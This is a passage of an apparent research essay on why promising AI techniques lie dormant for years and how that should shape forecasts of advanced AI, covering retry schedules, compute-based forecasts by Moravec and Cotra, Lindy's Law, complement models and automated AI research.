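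Since nobody can identify the right moment, he proposes that someone keep retrying good ideas that failed, at longer and longer intervals or whenever computing costs fall tenfold. This doesn't depend on getting either half right. The neuroscientist Edward Boyden calls such retrying "failure rebooting" and credits it for two of his laboratory's techniques, including one that physically expands tissue to make it easier to see under a microscope.

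Gwern compares the approach to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Each option's chance of being picked equals the current estimate of its chance of being the best. If a funder thinks three techniques have a 70%, 25% and 5% chance of being the best investment, the third still gets one trial in twenty. Failures reduce that share but never to zero. Because circumstances change, the funder should also occasionally raise the estimate for an old idea, in case the complement it lacked now exists.

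A neural language model first tested in 2003 would be retried in 2005, 2010 and 2020 if the intervals were 2.5, 5 and 10 years. The last retry would come four years after Google switched to neural translation. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 20 months, costs fall tenfold every five and a half years, so a schedule based on cost would put the retries in 2008, 2014 and 2019. The 2014 retry would have come just as researchers were building the first successful neural translators. For techniques that need computing power, it is therefore better to schedule retries by the cost of computing than by the number of years passed.

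Retrying also makes false alarms much less expensive. Suppose a funder in 2003 had chosen 100 promising techniques and paid for three retries of each, with each test taking one person two months. That comes to 50 person-years, which would have kept a team of three busy until about 2020. If one of the hundred had succeeded on the scale of the neural language model, the money would have been well spent. *Technology changes fast* makes a similar case for putting $10,000 into each of 100 ideas instead of $100,000 into each of ten. But two months of work would not have been enough to show an advantage that appears only in very large models, and a funder who spent ten times as much on each technique could afford only a tenth as many.

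### Can AI systems do the searching?

*Technology changes fast* points out that rediscovering an old idea is cheaper than inventing a new one but that nobody gets paid to catalogue forgotten technology. Computers have long been able to help people find overlooked ideas. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder involving similar blood properties. The two groups did not cite each other. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. Swanson later developed software to look for such connections.

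In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues ran a backtest, which most work on sleeping beauties lacks. They trained word2vec on abstracts published before a given year, then listed materials whose vectors were close to that of the word "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) but which no abstract had yet linked to that use. Materials in the top 50 were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. Most of the 50 still went unstudied in that time, and the test measured only whether materials were studied, which is a much lower bar than being useful.

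Large language models can search by meaning. In October 2025, the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used GPT-5 to look for solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. They found published solutions to ten. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 did not solve these problems itself, but the search shows that a model can find results that specialists have overlooked. False alarms were quick to rule out because a mathematician can read a proof and see whether it answers the question. Forecasters have no equally quick way to check whether a neglected training method would work in a large model.

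Spotting such a technique in advance requires experiments, and AI can increasingly help with those. Fichtl and colleagues describe STAR, a program that combines building blocks from many network designs, old and new, and improves the combinations through evolutionary search. It produced designs that beat carefully tuned Transformers and hybrids on several combinations of quality and efficiency. One of them, with slight changes, became LFM2, a model for phones and other small devices.

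Globaia summarizes an October 2026 estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speedup. AI mostly helps by assisting researchers, because it cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This is only indirect evidence about old ideas, but retesting a published method is well-specified work, so it should be among the easier tasks to hand over to AI. Cheaper labour doesn't reduce the cost of chips, however, which is most of the cost of testing techniques that show their advantage only at scale.

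Researchers could test whether a language model can spot such techniques by training it only on text from before 2004, then asking it to rank every technique in the conference papers of 2003 by its chance of success. The cut-off is needed because an ordinary model's training data includes what happened later. Talkie, the model trained on text up to 1930, shows that such a strict cut-off is possible. Researchers could then check where the neural language model appeared in the ranking and how many of the techniques above it had failed.

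## What do long gaps imply for forecasts of advanced AI?

Nobody can reliably pick the next dormant technique, but forecasters still have to decide how much the existence of such techniques should change their forecasts of advanced AI. People have drawn four conclusions from the same history, some implying that advanced AI will arrive sooner and others that it will arrive later.

### Computing power sets the date

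The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that AI programs improved about as fast as researchers got better computers. If so, the hardware sets the date. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

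10^6 × 10 × 100 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the computing power Moravec thought was needed to match the human brain. But he didn't expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought AI would arrive only when brain-level computing power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

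This forecast did well on hardware. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022 could perform about 8 × 10^13 operations per second and cost $1,600. Moravec also foresaw that big computers would do the training and small ones would run the copies. He guessed that the big ones might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, which was far too low, since a computer that powerful would take about 160 years to train Grok 4.

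Some of Moravec's earlier forecasts were less accurate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in the 1970s that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful enough computer in about ten years. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the time were already sufficient and joked that the field was missing "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The history of neural language models partly supports both views, since they lacked mainly computing power at first and mainly ideas later.

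In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed forecast of the same kind, about when AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her report used several "biological anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in all of evolution, to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, then projected when somebody could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low. Her median was about 2050. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she called affordability a proxy and said the real date could be earlier or later.

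Estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI differ enormously depending on the anchor. One anchor is the computation in 30 years of human life, which a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a later post by Cotra, put at about 10^23 operations, using Moravec's figure for the brain. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took three times that. So either the computing power for human-level AI was already affordable in 2020 and the algorithm was missing, or this is the wrong anchor.

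By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for advanced AI to about 2040, and many forecasters now expect it sooner still. The blogger Scott Alexander looks for the reason in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of her forecast with Epoch AI's data. "Effective compute", the compute available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which tripled every year when Cotra had expected a gain of about 30%. She had based that estimate mainly on one study of how much less compute it took each year to match AlexNet, and had said that this was the part of the forecast she had researched least.

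Such an error matters because increasing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. The tripling is uncertain, and at the low end of Ho's interval, where algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the same increase takes 16 years. Alexander also calls the forecast twenty years too late by comparing it with current opinion, but transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody knows yet how wrong the forecast of 2050 was.

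The best objection to the whole approach is that we can learn least from biology about the compute requirement, which is what we most need to know. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* calls estimating it the hard part. It points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who reportedly based his forecast *AI 2027* on Cotra's model, threw out the anchors and used his own estimates. For the neural language model, the requirement would have been meaningless without the design, because no amount of compute could have turned the 2003 network into ChatGPT.

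### A new approach would take decades

Others conclude from the long gaps that advanced AI must be decades away if it needs something other than today's language models. Brooks's time scales for research and deployment suggest this.

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that a new approach is necessary and denies that it must be far off. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for cases where we know almost nothing, which says that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In one common form, if the last comparable advance came T years ago, the chance of another within x years is

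P = x / (T + x)

The Transformer came out nine years ago, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If deep learning began in 2010, there is a 25% chance of an advance as big as that within about five years.

The law's forecast depends on the choice of T. Alexander also lists reasoning models, from 2024, as a landmark, and counting from those gives a median wait of two years. As Alexander notes, the law also has a heavy tail. If T is nine years, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

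A better objection is that counting decades from today assumes nobody has started work on the new technique. Google adopted a new approach to machine translation in 2016, and that approach dated from 2000. Someone who said in 2012 that translation needed a new approach, and was therefore decades from getting one, would have been wrong. The successor to today's language models, if there is one, may also have been in the literature for years.

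Alexander adds that most of the time between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done. This is only half right, because researchers also had to develop instruction tuning. He argues more convincingly that laboratories won't risk much on a new approach while language models keep improving, but would quickly try every existing proposal if progress stalled. A long wait for a new approach may therefore just mean that laboratories don't need one yet.

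### An obscure method could overtake quickly

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to future AI, thinks language models will never become fully general. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a different kind of AI, based on the same principles as the human brain, probably in 5 to 25 years. He thinks it would stay about as obscure as a minor research field until shortly before it far surpassed people, with zero to two years of work and no more than about 30 person-years of research in between.

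His argument runs roughly as follows:

- The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a fairly uniform learning system, and the human genome is too small to describe anything very complicated. So a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists, and researchers have not yet found it.
- Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A method that has to work things out for itself would look unimpressive for most of its development. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, it would need little further improvement to surpass people.
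- The method would need perhaps a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP if we start from GPT-4. That is a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took.
- From 2018 to 2023, language models had to wait for huge data centres and a large pool of trained experts. A newcomer would find both already there.

AlexNet is the best precedent for a sudden advance. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition after training on only two gaming graphics cards, when most computer vision researchers ignored neural networks. But earlier convolutional networks had been reading cheques for well over a decade, so people could see what such networks did before they came to dominate the field.

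Byrnes has to explain why nobody has yet found a method that would be worth so much. He concedes that such delays are rare for anything so profitable, but gives a few examples, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also notes that researchers were confused for decades about how to tell causes from correlations, until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. He expects language models to help find the new method only in the way that search engines and other research tools do. If language models do much more of the work than that, the method would arrive as part of a boom that people were already watching.

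The strongest reply is the first comment under the essay, where a reader argues that people will have an inefficient version of the new method before they have an efficient one. Even the inefficient version could be useful in a large data centre, so somebody would probably use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. Researchers could also combine the method with language models, so that it would add to existing trends instead of suddenly replacing them. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of a decent human player to better than the best.

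The neural language model supports the reader's view, because it first became useful as an addition to n-gram systems. Linear attention was also added to large models alongside ordinary attention. Byrnes could answer that these techniques did the same job as the ones they were added to, while his would do a different one. Still, a forecaster should give some probability to a new technique suddenly overtaking existing ones, without making that the main case.

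### If compute slows, algorithms slow too

Fourth, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most algorithmic progress. If a method's advantage grows with scale, each increase in compute also brings a gain in efficiency. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow efficiency gains too.

In the earlier worked example, the new method's efficiency relative to the old one grows as compute to the power 0.4. When compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency grows 1.9-fold and effective compute grows 9.5-fold. Now suppose growth in compute falls to 2.5-fold a year.

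| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 9.5-fold | 3.1 |
| Slowdown, algorithms keep their pace | 4.8-fold | 4.4 |
| Slowdown, algorithms depend on compute | 3.6-fold | 5.4 |

A forecaster who assumes a fixed yearly rate of algorithmic progress, as Cotra did, would miss the last year of that delay. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, builds on Moravec's and Cotra's work and also leaves this effect out. But someone who extends the scaling law of today's Transformers should not add the effect, because that curve already includes whatever the Transformer gains from scale.

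The best evidence against a tight link between compute and progress is Ho's observation that models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. A severe slowdown in compute growth might also push researchers towards methods that need less compute. But they would have to test these methods on the same scarce chips, so the link would probably weaken but not disappear.

### Waiting for the last complement

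A simple model can combine these views. Suppose a technique needs n complements, which arrive at times T_1 to T_n, and then some time I for people to put everything together. Its impact comes at

T = max(T_1, …, T_n) + I

The last complement to arrive decides the date, however early the others were. Imagine three complements, each with a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all three are there by then is

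0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Someone who looks at the complements one at a time will therefore be too optimistic. If each complement has the same chance of arriving every year, the median date for the last one is early 2036. If integration then takes two years, the median date for impact is early 2038, and the chance of impact by the end of 2030 is only 2.5%. Overlooking a complement makes the forecast even more optimistic. Bengio and colleagues' 2003 list, for example, omitted human answers to learn from. A fourth complement with a 50% chance would halve the 12.5%.

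But there are many techniques. Take twenty, each with a 3% chance of awakening within five years. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

So it can be reasonable to doubt every candidate and still expect a surprise. The surprise would usually be modest, because most awakenings are more like mixture of experts, which saves compute, than like a new kind of AI. If one awakening in ten changed the course of the field, the chance of such a change would be about 6%. The 3% is also a guess, because nobody has counted the failures well enough to measure it.

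Both sums assume independence, which is unrealistic. Chips, data and training methods tend to arrive together, since they all depend on how much money is going into AI. Suppose there is an even chance that the boom continues, and that each of the three complements then has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, compared with 10% if the boom ends. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is now

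0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 ≈ 36.5%

The twenty techniques may also be waiting for the same thing, such as a cheap analogue chip. Say the chip has a 20% chance of appearing within five years. If it does, each technique has a 15% chance of awakening, and otherwise none has any. That is still 3% each, but the chance of at least one awakening falls to

0.2 × (1 − 0.85^20) ≈ 19%

| Event | Independent | Shared complement | Completely linked |
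|---|---|---|---|
| All three complements by the end of 2030 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 50% |
| At least one of twenty techniques within five years | 46% | 19% | 3% |

Sharing therefore makes any one technique more likely to get everything it needs, and a long list of techniques less reassuring. It also makes awakenings cluster. In the example with the chip, if any technique awakens, about three do on average, compared with 1.3 when the techniques are independent. Something like this happened in the years after AlexNet.

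Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a related argument against Cotra's forecast. As Alexander describes it, advanced AI could come early because deep learning pays off quickly or because somebody invents a new approach, so the date depends on the faster of the two. In the model's terms, advanced AI arrives as soon as any one route has all its complements. Five independent routes that each had a 12.5% chance of producing advanced AI by a given date would together have a 49% chance. Real routes share chips, researchers and investors, so they aren't independent and the true figure would be lower.

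### Does automated research shorten the gaps?

AI systems could shorten the gap between a technique's invention and its impact by doing the research needed in between. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this has begun. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation leads to fully automated AI research in less than a year.

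Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI speeds up the research work but doesn't directly provide more chips or data. To double overall progress, it must therefore have sped up the work by much more than double. Suppose research work accounts for a share f of the time a step forward takes and AI makes that work s times as fast. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

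If f is 60%, doubling the overall speed requires research work to go six times as fast. Even infinitely fast research would multiply the overall speed by only 2.5. The important question is therefore whether chips or research work set the pace, and the 2026 evidence on this is mixed.

At OpenAI, AI agents do much of the routine work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved the software for running models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. OpenAI gives its own account in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

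Agents do worse at coming up with ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one published after the models' training data ended. The technique, self-distillation policy optimization, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of its gain, even though they ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. These are early results on one technique, so they can't show how agents would do on others.

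The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

If this is right, automated research should first shorten the gaps where the idea already exists but somebody still has to rebuild it, tune it and test it at several sizes. Such gaps make up a good part of the neural language model's history, in which even a working translation system took years to be widely adopted. Agents could also have tried the 2003 model again every time chips got cheaper. They would have helped less with inventing the attention mechanism, and not at all with building data centres.

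Automated research could also lengthen the wait for some techniques. Laboratories use their agents mostly to improve the models they already sell, so a rival technique has to catch up with models that improve twice as fast. The wait could become shorter for techniques that fit into language models and longer for those that would replace them.

### Changing the width and shape of a forecast

Long gaps give reasons to expect advanced AI both earlier and later, so simply adding ten years to the median forecast would be a mistake. It is better to forecast separately for the case where current methods are enough to build it and the case where they are not, and then combine the two forecasts.

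The table below does this with invented numbers. If current methods are enough, advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year and a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If they are not, the new approach follows Lindy's Law with a T of nine years, plus two years of integration. The mixture gives each case equal weight.

| Years until the chance reaches | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
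| Current methods are enough | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| A new approach is needed | 3 | 5 | 11 | 29 | 83 |
| Equal mixture | 1.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 16 | 39 |
| Equal mixture, after good news about current methods | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 13 | 38 |

Compared with the first row, allowing for the possibility that a new approach is needed moves the median by only two years but the 90% point by more than twenty. The forecast becomes lopsided, with a substantial chance of an early date and a long tail of late ones. Reporting only the median would hide nearly all of this change.

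The last row shows what happens if the five years in the first case shrink to three. News of this sort led some forecasters to shorten their timelines in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Such news should bring the early dates forward. It is much weaker evidence about how long a new approach would take if current methods fell short, so the late tail should hardly move.

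The tail of the forecast should also thin out gradually. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. This implies a 23% chance in the four years after 2036 if it had not arrived by then, but only a 20% chance in the ten years after 2040 if it had not arrived by then. Readers objected to such a sharp drop because nobody can know that progress would stall just then. In the mixture, the yearly chance falls slowly, because each year without success makes it more likely that a new approach is needed. After ten such years, the probability that one is needed would have risen from 50% to 68%.

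Forecasters also tend to make their ranges too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized Cotra's 2020 model for using single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range for each would have raised the probability of early dates above the 10% or less that her model gave them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast she made in January about the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. Weeks later, she expected it to exceed 100 hours.

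Besides widening the range for each input, a forecaster needs to account for inputs that move together. A slowdown in compute would delay progress with current methods, the discovery of better algorithms and the tests of neglected ones. A forecaster can allow for this by making one complete forecast in which investment in chips keeps growing and another in which it stalls, then weighting the two by their likelihood. This puts more probability on both very early and very late dates than varying each input separately would.

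Finally, forecasters need to estimate separately when an AI system will be able to do something and when it will change the economy. Faster research could bring the capability forward by years, but its economic effects would still depend on the slow changes in organizations and laws that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.
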